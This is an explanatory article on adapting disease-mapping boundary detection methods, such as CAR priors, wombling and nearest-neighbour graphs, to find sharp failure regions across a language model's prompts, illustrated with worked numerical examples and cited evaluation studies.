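# Spatial boundary detection for finding sharp failure regions in a model's input space

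## What disease maps and model evaluations have in common

Spatial boundary detection is a group of statistical methods for finding where a quantity jumps between neighbouring areas on a map. Statisticians use it mostly on disease maps, because the risk of an illness can differ greatly between adjacent districts. People who test AI models have a similar problem, because two prompts that look almost alike can have very different failure rates (the probability that a model fails on a given prompt under fixed settings). Most evaluations report an average over a benchmark, a standard set of test prompts, which doesn't show where such jumps are.

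Jo (2026), in *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away to wash the car. The correct answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. Jo tested the question under three system prompts, the standing instructions that come before a user's message. Under a ten-line prompt, the model answered correctly 20 times out of 20. The other two prompts came from an interview-coaching product, ran to more than 60 lines, and differed only in the user profile. The model answered correctly 6 times out of 20 when the profile centred on a role at OpenAI and 0 times out of 20 when it centred on a role at Anthropic. A split as lopsided as 6 and 0 would occur about one time in fifty even if the profile made no difference, so the contrast between the two profiles is only suggestive. The overall success rate is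 43% (26 out of 60), which doesn't match the rate under any of the three prompts.

Larger studies find similar effects in less odd settings. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) tested small open models with the task instruction moved away from the text it referred to. On single-sentence classification, this lowered the accuracy of all five of their main models by 0.06 to 0.47 on a scale of 0 to 1. Llama-3.2-3B fell from 0.75 to 0.28 at sorting news items by topic. On two reasoning benchmarks, the same move made almost no difference. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) reports a milder effect in models predicting people's answers to survey questions. Reversing the order of the answer options changed about 10% of the predictions of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5, compared with 1 to 3% from random variation between runs. This kind of sensitivity varies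 by region of the input space, which is the set of inputs a model can receive, together with a chosen notion of which inputs are close to each other.

Newer models may have fewer jumps. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between a sure payment and a gamble worth 10 tokens on average, and varied the text of the offer in 68 ways that should not matter. They measured how much the sure amount at which each model switched between the two options varied across the 80% of wordings whose results varied least. The spread was less than 0.01 tokens for GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and about 0.9 for Claude Opus 5. (The paper's text calls Opus 5 the most stable of the four, but a larger spread means less stability.) This is a single task, though, and leaving out the other 20% of wordings could hide one that has a large effect.

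An average can also be accurate without showing which inputs fail. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, ran 5,694 safety prompts through a small open model, Qwen 2.5 7B, five times each and then, separately, 150 times each. The share of unsafe responses was 7.50% with five runs and 7.54% with 150, while the number of prompts with at least one unsafe response rose from 771 to 1,554. Five runs per prompt were enough to estimate the average, but they found only about half as many of the prompts that can fail.

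### How a disease map works

Lee and Mitchell (2011), in *Boundary detection in disease mapping studies*, mapped lung cancer in and around Glasgow across 271 small administrative areas, with a median population of about 4,200. For each area, they compared the observed count of residents diagnosed between 2001 and 2005 with the expected count, which is how many would have been diagnosed at Scotland-wide rates, given the residents' ages and sexes. Dividing the observed count by the expected count gives the standardised incidence ratio. A ratio of 2 means that an area had twice as many cases as expected.

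Ratios from small areas are noisy. Suppose an area has 4 expected cases and its true risk is average. Chance alone will produce 8 or more cases, a ratio of at least 2, about 5% of the time. On a map of 271 such areas, about 14 would appear to have at least double the normal risk when none does. With 100 expected cases per area, this would practically never happen. Evaluation results are also noisy when each prompt gets only a few runs. On *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026), a benchmark of 200 questions for AI agents that use a scientific simulator, an agent built on GPT-5.1 answered 118 questions correctly in some of its four runs and incorrectly in others.

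The usual remedy is a model with two layers:

Y_k ~ Poisson(E_k R_k)

ln(R_k) = x_kᵀβ + φ_k

The top line treats the number of cases Y_k in area k as a draw from a Poisson distribution, the standard distribution for counts of rare events. Its mean is the expected count E_k times the area's true relative risk R_k. The lower line breaks the logarithm of that risk into parts. Known risk factors, such as the share of smokers, go into x_k, and β holds their effects. The remaining part, the random effect φ_k, is an unknown adjustment to the area's rate, which the model estimates jointly with those of all the other areas.

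The joint estimation uses geography through an adjacency matrix W, which has a 1 for each pair of areas that share a border and a 0 for every other pair. Under a conditional autoregressive (CAR) prior, each random effect is likely to be close to the average of its neighbours' effects. The reasoning is that people on either side of an administrative line mostly breathe the same air and have similar jobs and habits, so the cases in one area are evidence about the risk in the next. Neighbours strongly influence the estimate for an area with 4 expected cases but have little effect on the estimate for an area with 400. Statisticians call this borrowing strength, and it makes the map much less noisy.

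It also assumes that risk varies smoothly, which is false in parts of Glasgow. Rich and poor neighbourhoods there can be adjacent but have very different rates of smoking and illness, and a prior that pulls the estimated risks of neighbours together will do so for these too. Boundary-aware priors are designed to avoid this, and can weaken or remove the link between two neighbours that differ.

### From districts to prompts

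The left-hand column below is established practice in disease mapping. The right-hand column is a proposed translation.

| Disease map | Model evaluation |
|---|---|
| District | Cell: a group of similar prompts, or a single prompt |
| Population over a period of years | n generations (separate responses to the same input) |
| Observed cases | Failures among the n generations |
| Expected cases | n times the failure rate over the whole benchmark |
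| Known risk factors | Topic, length, language, format |
| Shared border | Similarity above a level that the evaluator chooses |
| Poisson distribution | Binomial distribution |

A model that answers a prompt n times can fail at most n times, so the number of failures is binomial rather than Poisson, with n trials and failure probability p. The two distributions are nearly the same when failures are rare, but at a failure rate of 50% the Poisson distribution overstates the variance by a factor of two. The random effect then acts on ln(p/(1−p)) instead of ln(R), which keeps p between 0 and 1. Broadwater and Broadwater also give each prompt its own fixed failure probability. Under this assumption, a prompt that fails 2% of the time has a 90% chance of passing five runs in a row and a 5% chance of passing 150 in a row.

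The shared border is the weakest parallel in the table. Two people with the same map of Glasgow will list nearly the same 701 borders, though some judgement is involved. Lee and Mitchell did not count areas on opposite banks of the Clyde as neighbours, so their method could not find a boundary across the river. Prompts have no borders, so the evaluator has to pick a measure of similarity, and two prompts that are neighbours under one measure may be far apart under another.

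Districts also cover the whole region without gaps, and each Glasgow area has about five neighbours. Benchmark prompts are scattered points with any number of untested prompts between them, so a large difference in results between two "neighbours" may only mean that they aren't very close.

An evaluator can pay for another hundred responses to a prompt to get a better estimate, whereas a disease map of Glasgow for 2001 to 2005 is limited to the cases that occurred in those years. When the budget allows for more responses, the evaluator has less need to borrow information from neighbouring prompts.

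### Boundaries, clusters, outliers and slopes

Four patterns are easy to confuse on a map. The failure rates here are invented and cover six cells in a row, each bordering only the cells beside it.

| Pattern | Failure rate in each cell (%) |
|---|---|
| Boundary | 2, 3, 2, 41, 40, 42 |
| Cluster | 2, 3, 41, 40, 2, 3 |
| Isolated outlier | 2, 3, 2, 41, 3, 2 |
| Gentle slope | 2, 10, 18, 26, 34, 42 |

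A boundary is an abrupt change in rate between two neighbouring cells, whereas a cluster is a group of adjacent cells with raised rates. Boundaries often run round the edge of a cluster, and Lee and Mitchell see showing how far a cluster extends as one benefit of finding them. But boundaries need not enclose anything. In the sequence 2, 3, 42, 30, 17, 5, the rate jumps from 3 to 42 and then falls in smaller steps, so there is a boundary on only one side of the peak. On a two-dimensional map, a boundary line can end without closing into a loop.

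A failure region is a connected group of inputs whose failure rate is above a stated threshold, and it may have no boundary either. With a threshold of 30%, the last two cells of the gentle slope form a failure region, but the failure rate rises by 8 points at the region's edge, the same as at every other step in the row.

Epidemiologists commonly find clusters with scan statistics, which *New Insight of Spatial Scan Statistics via Regression Model* (2025) describes and extends. A scan moves a window over the map and compares the rate inside it with the rate outside. It can raise false alarms, and in simulations in *Improving Disease Risk Estimation in Small Areas* (2025), two cluster detectors flagged clusters on maps that had none. Even a scan that works perfectly only identifies a group of cells, without measuring how sharply the rate changes at the group's edge.

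An isolated outlier has a jump in failure rate on every side. If its rate comes from only a few runs, it may be a fluke, and more runs will show whether it is. If the high rate is real, the prompt may be the only tested point in a failure region that lies between the benchmark's other prompts.

Some failures of learned systems extend over regions. *Where World Models Break* (2026) describes a search for inputs that cause large prediction errors in world models, which predict how an environment will change. New inputs close to these also had larger errors than inputs close to ones with middling errors or ones chosen at random. In one case, changing only the starting position raised the error from 13.2 to 89.0 pixels. These two values are not enough to establish a boundary, since a gradual rise over a long distance could produce the same pair.

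### Wombling

The statistical search for boundaries is called wombling, after William Womble, whose article "Differential systematics" appeared in *Science* in 1951. Geneticists, ecologists, linguists and epidemiologists adopted it. If the data come with exact locations, the natural approach is to fit a surface and find where it is steepest. But health authorities often release only district totals, for confidentiality, so there is no surface to differentiate.

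Lu and Carlin (2005), in *Bayesian areal wombling for geographical boundary analysis*, developed a version for such totals. They derived the boundaries from a fitted Bayesian hierarchical model, whereas existing software applied fixed rules to the figures. Such a model combines the data with stated prior assumptions and gives probabilities for the unknown quantities. Their example was the late detection of colorectal cancer in Minnesota counties.

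Sacla Aide's 2023 thesis, *Review of Bayesian hierarchical areal wombling techniques with application to COVID-19*, searched for papers from 1951 to April 2023 and found only 24 that applied wombling to area-level health data. In its analysis of COVID-19 in Belgium, the older algorithmic approach generally produced more boundaries than the model-based one. Some of the extra boundaries are presumably noise, and some may be real jumps that the model smoothed away.

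### Distances between texts

Mapping prompts requires distances between them, which usually come from an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text. Real embeddings are long (Broadwater and Broadwater used 1,024 numbers per prompt), but two numbers are enough for an example. Suppose that "How do I stop a Python process?" becomes (0.90, 0.10), "How do I kill a Python process?" becomes (0.85, 0.15) and "How do I kill weeds in a lawn?" becomes (0.20, 0.90). The two software questions are 0.07 apart, and the gardening question is about 1 away from both.

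A Gaussian process is a probability model for an unknown function, here the failure rate, in which nearby inputs have correlated values. The kernel sets the strength of the correlation. With the kernel e^(−d/0.5), where d is the distance between two prompts, "How do I kill a Python process?" has a correlation of 0.87 with the question about stopping a Python process and 0.14 with the one about killing weeds. Suppose a failure is a needless refusal, and an evaluator expects a failure rate of 10% on every prompt, with equal uncertainty about each. If the evaluator then measures 40% on "How do I kill a Python process?", the estimate for each other prompt rises by its correlation times the 30-point difference. The estimate rises to 36% for "stop a Python process" and 14% for weeds. A CAR prior works similarly, but uses a list of neighbours instead of distances between all pairs.

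The prediction in this example could easily be backwards. A model that refuses prompts because they contain the word "kill" would also refuse the gardening question, but never the one with "stop". The embedding groups texts by meaning, while the model under test may be responding to something else.

Broadwater and Broadwater have some evidence on how often prompts with similar meanings have similar failure rates. They took the prompts with no failures in five runs and ranked them by how many of their 20 nearest prompts had failed. For Qwen 2.5 7B, 16% of the ranked prompts failed at least once in 150 further runs. In the top tenth of the ranking, the share was 2.3 times as high, or about 37%. For Gemma 3n E4B, another small model, it was 1.8 times as high. A prompt's neighbours clearly help predict whether it will fail, but about 63% of the prompts in Qwen's top tenth never failed in the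 further runs. Broadwater and Broadwater warn against assuming that similar prompts always have similar failure probabilities.

### What evaluators have tried

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published study that fits a CAR prior or a wombling method to a language model's failures. Several papers use related tools for other purposes.

*ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) fits a Gaussian process to a model's scores over prompts. The kernel can come from an embedding or from the results of other models, in which case two questions are close if other models tend to get both right or both wrong. This is a smoothing-based evaluation, meaning that it estimates performance at some inputs partly from results at others. It needed 8 to 65 times fewer samples than competing methods to estimate the true average to within 1%. The same Gaussian process also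 guides a search for failure regions, defined as inputs whose error score is above a threshold. The search target does not depend on how sharply the score changes at the edge of a region.

*Embedding by Elicitation* (2026) also fits a Gaussian process to prompts, to write better system prompts. *SAGE* (2026), which also aims to improve prompts, borrows the semivariogram from spatial statistics. A semivariogram plots half the average squared difference between values against the distance between their locations, showing how quickly similarity fades. The fitted range, which measures how far correlation extends, was 0.66 for accuracy on one task and under 0.2 on two others, so accuracy varies much more smoothly across prompts on some tasks than on others. Each point on the plot is an average over many pairs, so a few abrupt changes could go unnoticed.

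The evaluation method most similar to a disease map is in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, by Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2025) at the Alan Turing Institute. The method groups prompts by their embeddings, assumes that every prompt in a group has the same success probability, and treats the number of successes in repeated runs as binomial. On four sets of attack prompts and two small models, this reduced the average error in predicting results for held-out prompts by 4 to 73%, so pooling similar prompts evidently helps. But the method has no counterpart to W. It treats the groups as independent and doesn't compare the rates of adjacent groups. It also assumes there are no jumps within a group, since all the prompts there share one probability. Llewellyn and colleagues list letting rates vary within a group as a possible extension.

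## Turning a set of prompts into a map with neighbours

CAR priors and wombling both need an adjacency matrix. For prompts, the evaluator has to choose one, and two reasonable choices can produce different boundaries from the same test results.

The choice of neighbours matters even on a real map. *Spatial smoothing in Bayesian models* (Duncan, White and Mengersen, 2017) compared 17 ways of filling in the matrix, using lip cancer counts from 56 Scottish counties and three artificial maps. Some used shared borders, some used distance, and others treated areas as close if they had similar values of a known risk factor, wherever they lay. On one artificial map, where the underlying risks were spatially random, a standard test found no significant similarity between areas that touch (p = 0.26). When neighbours were defined by the risk factor, the same test on the same counts found strong similarity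 (p < 0.0001). Both results are valid, because the risk factor was correlated with the risk. Shared borders generally gave the best fit, and a few neighbours per area worked better than many.

An evaluator has four main options.

| Map | What goes in | What counts as adjacent |
|---|---|---|
| Template grid | Prompts generated from a template with adjustable settings, such as length, number size and language | Cells one step apart on one setting |
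| Nearest-neighbour graph | Embeddings of existing prompts | Prompts on each other's lists of closest prompts |
| Edit graph | Many versions of the same prompt | Versions that differ by one edit |
| Score distance | Other models' results on the same prompts | Prompts with similar patterns of passes and failures |

### Template grids

A grid makes boundaries easiest to read, because the evaluator knows exactly what changed between neighbouring cells. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Patil, Kumar and colleagues (2026) generated algebra problems with nine settings, raising one at a time while keeping the other eight at their minimum. They used 50 problems at each level. GPT-4o Mini solved every problem with up to four dependent steps and none with five or more. All seven models in the study, which are small or old by the standards of late 2026, had perfect scores on sums of up to 12 separate products and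 collapsed somewhere between 20 and 30 products.

A grid can only locate a boundary to within the spacing of its levels. *Evaluating Relational Reasoning in LLMs with REL* (2026) varied the number of digits in the entries of matrix puzzles. On one puzzle type, a GPT model's accuracy was 0.912 with 5 digits, 0.872 with 10 and 0.360 with 20. Accuracy fell by 0.8 percentage points per digit over the first interval and 5.1 over the second. It may have dropped abruptly at, for example, 14 digits, or declined steadily from 10 to 20. Only tests at sizes in between could distinguish these two cases.

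Raising one setting at a time also leaves most of the grid empty. Patil and colleagues tested nine lines that start from the same corner, so they could not have found a boundary that appears only when two settings are high together. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) crosses two settings, reporting accuracy on arithmetic problems by the length of the numbers and the structure of the carries. But the number of carries and the length of the longest carry chain don't fully rank the problems by difficulty, so other sources of difficulty vary within each cell and don't appear on the map.

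Some settings, such as language, have no natural order, unlike the number of digits. An evaluator could treat all languages as neighbours or link only those that share a script or family. Either way, a "boundary" between two languages is just a difference between two categories.

The map also depends on which number each cell records. *Diverse Prompts* (Santos, Julia and Nascimento, 2025) sorted prompts into bins by number of worked examples, word count and depth of reasoning, and kept the best prompt in each bin. On a logical deduction task, only prompts with no worked examples scored above 55%. This is a boundary in the best achievable accuracy, and typical prompts may have no such boundary. *Manifold of Failure* (Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) mapped safety failures on a 25 by 25 grid and kept only the worst result per cell, so a cell with one severe failure looks the same as a cell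 full of them. To map failure rates, an evaluator would need to sample prompts within each cell without regard to their results, and then average the results.

### Nearest-neighbour graphs

Most benchmarks consist of prompts that people have already written, which rarely fit a grid. A nearest-neighbour graph can link any collection of texts, in these steps:

1. Choose an embedding model and compute an embedding for each prompt.
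2. Scale every embedding to length 1, so that only its direction matters.
3. Compute the distance between every pair. The usual choice is cosine distance, d = 1 − e_i·e_j, which is 0 for two embeddings that point the same way, 1 for two at right angles and 2 for two that point in opposite directions.
4. For each prompt, list the k closest others.
5. Make the links symmetric. Prompt A may be on B's list when B is not on A's, and the evaluator has to decide whether one listing is enough (a union graph) or both are necessary (a mutual graph).
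6. Give each link a weight, either 1 for all of them or a number that falls with distance.
7. Count the separate pieces of the graph, and read a sample of linked pairs to see whether they look like neighbours.

Broadwater and Broadwater built a graph of this kind on their 5,694 safety prompts, with k = 20, the union rule and a weight of 1/(1+d). The rule links at most 113,880 of the 16.2 million possible pairs, or 0.7%. The weights vary little. A neighbour at distance 0.1 gets 0.91 and one at 0.5 gets 0.67. They used the graph to help predict failures and did not look for boundaries on it.

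For embeddings of length 1, straight-line distance and cosine distance give every prompt the same k nearest neighbours, because the squared straight-line distance is exactly twice the cosine distance. The choice between them affects only the weights, unless the evaluator links all pairs closer than some threshold instead of the k nearest.

Pranjić, Koloski and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Graph Construction Enables Robust Spectral Clustering of Texts*, tried both rules on 7,532 newsgroup posts. The graph had 1,505 separate pieces with k = 1, 49 with k = 2, six with k = 3, two with k = 4 and one with k = 5. To join all the posts with a distance threshold, they had to link every pair closer than 0.77. That made about a million links and gave the average post 268 neighbours, compared with about 8 with k = 5. A threshold loose enough to reach the most isolated texts links far too many pairs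 in the crowded areas.

No links run between separate pieces of the map, so the model can't share information or find a boundary between them. A very large k, on the other hand, links prompts with little in common.

Published rules for choosing k give different values. *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering* (2007) suggests a k on the order of log n for n points, and *Construction of the similarity matrix for the spectral clustering method* (2019) quotes 1 + ⌊log₂ n⌋, which gives 13 for 5,694 prompts. A theoretical result that Pranjić and colleagues cite, k ≥ 5.1774 · log n, gives 45. All three are meant to keep the graph in one piece, which does not by itself make neighbours comparable. According to Duncan and colleagues, the advice in disease mapping is to use about four to six neighbours. An evaluator would do best to try several values and be suspicious of any boundary that appears with only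 one of them.

Near-duplicates also complicate the choice. Broadwater and Broadwater's benchmark has 314 groups of prompts, with an average of about 18 prompts per group, and the prompts in each group share the same intent. With k = 5, a prompt's neighbours could all be variants of the same request, and the graph would have few links for comparing different kinds of request.

The union and mutual rules differ most for isolated prompts. Suppose there is a group of 40 near-identical prompts and one unusual prompt far away. With k = 20, the unusual prompt's nearest neighbours are all in the group, but it isn't among the nearest neighbours of any prompt there. The union rule creates 20 links to it and the mutual rule creates none. If the unusual prompt fails and the group doesn't, the union graph will show a boundary across a wide gap of untested inputs, while the mutual graph will leave the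 prompt without neighbours. Islands cause a similar problem in disease mapping. *Development of the Australian Cancer Atlas* describes 12 island areas with no land border, which the atlas joins by hand to at least one other area, usually the part of the mainland with a bridge or ferry to the island. An evaluator could also link an isolated prompt by hand, or write new prompts to fill the gap.

A nearest-neighbour graph can show boundaries between topics or styles that the embedding separates, but it doesn't identify what changed between two neighbours. The best coordinates may also depend on the model under test. Broadwater and Broadwater trained predictors on different descriptions of the prompts and counted the hidden failures (failures on prompts that had passed the first five runs) in the top-ranked tenth. For Qwen 2.5 7B, predictors using 35 surface features, such as length, punctuation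 and keywords, found 2.48 times as many as random selection, and those using embeddings found 2.44 times as many. For Gemma 3n E4B, the figures were 1.12 and 1.73, but these come from only 24 and 37 failures, so the gap between them is uncertain.

### Edit graphs

In an edit graph, two versions of a prompt are neighbours if a single change turns one into the other, such as replacing a dash with a colon, lower case with capitals, or a word with its synonym. If the model's performance jumps between neighbours, we know which change triggered it. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023) used this approach on prompt formats. When answers had to begin with the exact expected text, 24% of single changes moved accuracy by at least 5 points, compared with 11% when graders compared the probabilities the model gave to each possible answer. Some of the boundaries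 found with exact matching may therefore come from the grading, since a new format can lead a model to phrase a correct answer differently.

The two sides of an edit need the same underlying questions. In one comparison, *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* compares answers written in the normal order with answers written last digit first, using 384 problems on one side and 192 different ones on the other. If the true accuracy were 90% on both sides, the measured accuracies would still differ by 5 points or more about one time in twenty. The paper notes that its differences combine the effect of answer order with sampling variation.

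Edit graphs are good for finding boundaries between wordings of one request, but they can't show how that request relates to others. They also grow quickly. A format with ten features and four options each has only 30 neighbours, but there are 4¹⁰ (about a million) possible formats. A small edit can also make a large change in meaning. Adding "not" to an instruction reverses the correct answer, so a jump in the failure rate between the two versions may reflect a different task.

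### Distances from other models' scores

Distances can also be calculated from other models' results, one of the options in *ProEval*. For example, if ten models have each been tested on every prompt, the distance between two prompts could be the number of models that passed one and failed the other. The calculation doesn't use the prompts' text, so prompts that look unrelated but are hard for the same reason can end up close together on the map.

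However, the map is coarse. Ten pass-or-fail results allow only 1,024 patterns, and prompts that every model passes all land on the same point. A new prompt has no position until the other models have answered it.

Score distances can also hide a boundary that the model under test shares with the other models, so they are better suited to finding boundaries it does not share. Suppose that all ten models and the model under test fail when numbers have more than ten digits. Prompts with short numbers are then at distance 0 from one another and at distance 10 from prompts with long numbers. In a nearest-neighbour graph with enough prompts of both kinds, no link joins the two groups, so no pair of neighbours shows a jump, even though the change is as sharp as possible.

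Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *ProbeLLM* that embeddings of prompts alone group failures by topic and mix different kinds of error, so they add a description of the tested model's error to each text before embedding it. They also pair failures at the edge of each group with the nearest verified success, to help identify where the failures stop. Adding the descriptions is a sensible way to sort known failures, but it would be circular for building W. Only failures have errors to describe, so the distances would depend on the outcome and would separate failures from successes whether or not the inputs differ.

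### The effect of dimension

A disease map has two dimensions, but a map of prompts may have many more. If an evaluator splits each axis into ten intervals, two axes give 100 cells and sixteen axes give 10¹⁶. An evaluator testing a million cells per second would need more than 300 years to cover all 10¹⁶. Each cell also has more neighbours in higher dimensions. If neighbours must share a full side, a cell inside a two-dimensional grid has 4, and one inside a sixteen-dimensional grid has 32. If every cell that touches it counts as a neighbour, the numbers are 8 and about 43 million.

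Boundaries also get larger as the number of dimensions grows. Matchev, Roman and Shyamsundar (2020) point out in *Finding Wombling Boundaries in LHC Data with Voronoi and Delaunay Tessellations* that a boundary has one dimension fewer than the space it divides, so it is a curve in two dimensions, a surface in three and a 15-dimensional hypersurface in sixteen. A straight boundary across the grid above runs along 10 cell edges in two dimensions and 10¹⁵ cell faces in sixteen. Nobody could trace all of a boundary that large, so a realistic aim is to find some of the places where it passes between tested prompts.

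Matchev and colleagues, who work with particle collisions, avoid choosing k. They give each data point the region of space that is closer to it than to any other point, and treat two points as neighbours if their regions touch. In two dimensions, each point has about six neighbours. For randomly scattered points, the average is about 15 in three dimensions and keeps rising as dimensions are added, so the method is impractical for an embedding with 1,024 numbers.

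A nearest-neighbour graph has the same number of links per prompt in any dimension, but the links get longer as the number of dimensions grows. If 5,694 points are spread evenly over a square with sides of length 1, neighbours are about 0.013 apart. In a sixteen-dimensional cube with sides of the same length, they are about 0.58 apart.

Real prompts may occupy far fewer dimensions than their embeddings have. Cai, Huang and He (2026), in *Projection-Free Evolution Strategies for Continuous Prompt Search*, studied prompts made of adjustable numbers instead of words for RoBERTa-Large, an older model. A 50-token prompt for this model has 51,200 coordinates, but they estimated that the directions in which prompts could be improved fill at most about 250 dimensions. That is still too many for a grid, since splitting each axis in half would give about 10⁷⁵ cells. When they restricted the search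 to 500 randomly chosen dimensions, twice their estimate, the best prompts they found were worse on all seven tasks than those from an unrestricted search.

### False and hidden cliffs

Reducing dimensions can make a boundary appear where none exists. Suppose a model's failure rate on word problems is 4 percentage points for each digit in the numbers, so it rises gradually, with no jumps.

| Prompt | Length in words | Digits | Failure rate (%) |
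|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 2 | 8 |
| B | 31 | 12 | 48 |
| C | 32 | 3 | 12 |
| D | 33 | 11 | 44 |

An evaluator who maps these prompts by length alone gets failure rates of 8, 48, 12 and 44%, with a sharp jump between every pair of neighbours. Adding the number of digits as a second axis puts A and C together at one end and B and D at the other. Prompts with four to ten digits would fall between the two groups, and the failure rate would change gradually across them.

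t-SNE and UMAP, the popular methods for drawing embeddings in two dimensions, can also separate neighbours. Liu, Ma and Zhong (2024), in *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods*, ran t-SNE on 500 points from two overlapping clouds. The points were already two-dimensional and needed no compression, but t-SNE still drew the clouds as separate clusters or broke them into small fragments, depending on its settings. An evaluator who saw failures on one side of such a gap might mistake it for a boundary. It is safer to compute neighbours from the full embeddings and use the picture only for display, as Broadwater and Broadwater did.

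The opposite error is to miss a real cliff. Suppose a different model fails on 2% of word problems whose numbers have up to ten digits and 90% of those with longer numbers, and the embedding captures a problem's topic but not its numbers. If half the prompts on every topic have long numbers, the failure rate is 46% for shopping, travel and cooking alike. The map is flat, although the failure rate jumps by 88 points at the eleventh digit. If long numbers instead appear in 10% of the shopping problems and 80% of the cooking problems, the failure rates become 11% and 72%. The map then shows a cliff between the two topics, although topic has no effect on failure.

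Embeddings seem to be poor at representing numbers. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) tested 13 embedding models on questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?" Each question had two candidate answers that differed only in the number, and only one met the condition. On average, the question's embedding was closer to that of the correct answer 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For four-digit whole numbers, the average was 50%. The test also depends on how well embeddings represent words like "over" and "below", so two prompts with different numbers may still have somewhat different embeddings. But an evaluator who suspects that number size matters should add it as a separate coordinate.

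That only works for features the evaluator has thought of. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) started from groups of school mathematics problems that people had labelled by skill. GPT-3.5-turbo got at least a third of the problems wrong in each of five skills, which together accounted for 37.6% of its errors. An established method that clusters embeddings did not recover these groups well. Methods that asked a language model to describe the failures also had mixed results, so embeddings may not be the only obstacle.

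## How a smoothing prior flattens a sharp change

With an adjacency matrix, an evaluator could fit the standard disease-mapping model to a set of failure counts. The model's CAR prior gives the random effects a joint normal distribution with mean zero and covariance matrix

σ²(D − ρW)⁻¹

W is the adjacency matrix, and D is a diagonal matrix of each cell's number of neighbours. The variance σ² sets how far effects can depart from those nearby, and ρ, usually between 0 and 1, sets how closely each effect follows its neighbours.

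The prior is easier to understand one cell at a time. If we knew all the other effects, the effect of cell i would be normally distributed with

mean = ρ × (average of the neighbours' effects)

variance = σ² / (number of neighbours)

Suppose that ρ is 0.9, σ² is 0.4, and a cell has four neighbours whose effects average 1. The prior for that cell's effect then has a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of about 0.32. If the cell lies across a boundary and its true effect is −1, that effect is six standard deviations below the mean. A boundary of that size is nearly impossible under the prior, and only strong data from the cell itself can outweigh the prior.

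The neighbours have no influence when ρ is 0. When ρ is 1, the mean is exactly the neighbours' average, and the model is called the intrinsic CAR prior. This prior restricts only the differences between neighbours, which don't change if the same amount is added to every effect. As a result, the matrix D − W has no inverse, and modellers usually require the effects to sum to zero.

### The Besag–York–Mollié and Leroux versions

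The most widely used version comes from Besag, York and Mollié (1991), in *Bayesian Image Restoration, with Two Applications in Spatial Statistics*, which started from the problem of removing noise from pictures. Their model, usually called BYM, splits each random effect in two:

φ_i = u_i + v_i

The u_i follow an intrinsic CAR prior, while the v_i are independent of one another and have their own variance, τ². A cell can therefore differ from its neighbours through v_i. *Assessing Spatial Disparities* (Wu and Banerjee, 2025) uses a later version, BYM2, which has one total variance and a parameter for the share that is spatial.

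The Leroux prior has only one set of effects. The mean for cell i, given the others, is

ρ × (sum of the neighbours' effects) / (ρ × number of neighbours + 1 − ρ)

This is a weighted average of the neighbours' effects and zero. With four neighbours averaging 1 and ρ at 0.5, the mean is 0.8.

In all these versions, each parameter has a single value for the whole map. Lee and Mitchell (2012), in *Locally adaptive spatial smoothing using conditional autoregressive models*, point out that if most neighbouring areas are similar, the model will estimate a ρ close to 1 and smooth across every border, including the few where risk jumps. The v_i in BYM don't solve this, since τ² is also the same everywhere. A value large enough for one cell to stand out also lets noise through in all the others.

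The strength of the smoothing can vary greatly with these parameters. In *On prior smoothing with discrete spatial data*, Retegui, Gelfand and colleagues (2025) simulated disease counts for the 47 provinces of peninsular Spain and fitted an intrinsic CAR prior with different values of σ². They measured smoothing on a scale from 0%, where the raw rates are unchanged, to 100%, where every province gets the average rate. Smoothing was 1% with σ² at 0.25, 29% at 0.0025 and 88% at 0.0001. Under the Leroux prior, ρ had less influence than σ². With σ² at 0.0025, raising ρ from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the smoothing from 14% to 28%.

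### A cliff and an isolated failure

The effect on a boundary can be worked out by hand. Let y_i be the raw failure rate in cell i and x_i the smoothed rate. If the noise in the raw rates is normal, an intrinsic CAR prior leads to the smoothed rates that minimise

Σ (x_i − y_i)² + Σ (x_i − x_j)²

The first sum runs over all cells and penalises departures from the data. The other runs over all pairs of neighbours and penalises differences between them. Both have a weight of 1 here, which corresponds to a noise variance equal to σ². (A real model would work with ln(p/(1−p)) instead of the rates themselves, but the arithmetic is simpler this way.)

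At the minimum, each smoothed rate is the plain average of the cell's own raw rate and its neighbours' smoothed rates. For six cells in a row with a cliff in the middle, the solution is:

| Cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw rate | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Smoothed rate | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.90 |

The third cell, for instance, is the average of 0.05, 0.15 and 0.70. The jump between the third and fourth cells falls from 0.90 to 0.40, and the cells around it form a slope.

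The prior flattens a sharp change because it penalizes the squared difference between neighboring cells. A rise of 0.90 in one step has a penalty of 0.81, but three steps of 0.30 have a total penalty of only 0.27. Spreading the rise over several cells therefore reduces the penalty by more than it increases the misfit to the data. The sum of penalty and misfit is 0.81 for the raw rates and 0.36 for the smoothed ones.

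A single failing cell among cells that never fail loses even more:

| Cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw rate | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Smoothed rate | 1/11 | 2/11 | 5/11 | 2/11 | 1/11 |

The middle cell's estimated failure rate drops to about 0.45. If the evaluator defines a failure region as cells with a rate above 0.5, the map no longer has one, even though the model failed every time in that cell. The average is still 0.2 over the five cells and 0.5 in the six-cell example, so checking the smoothed results against the overall average would not reveal the problem.

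### Data, region size and number of neighbours

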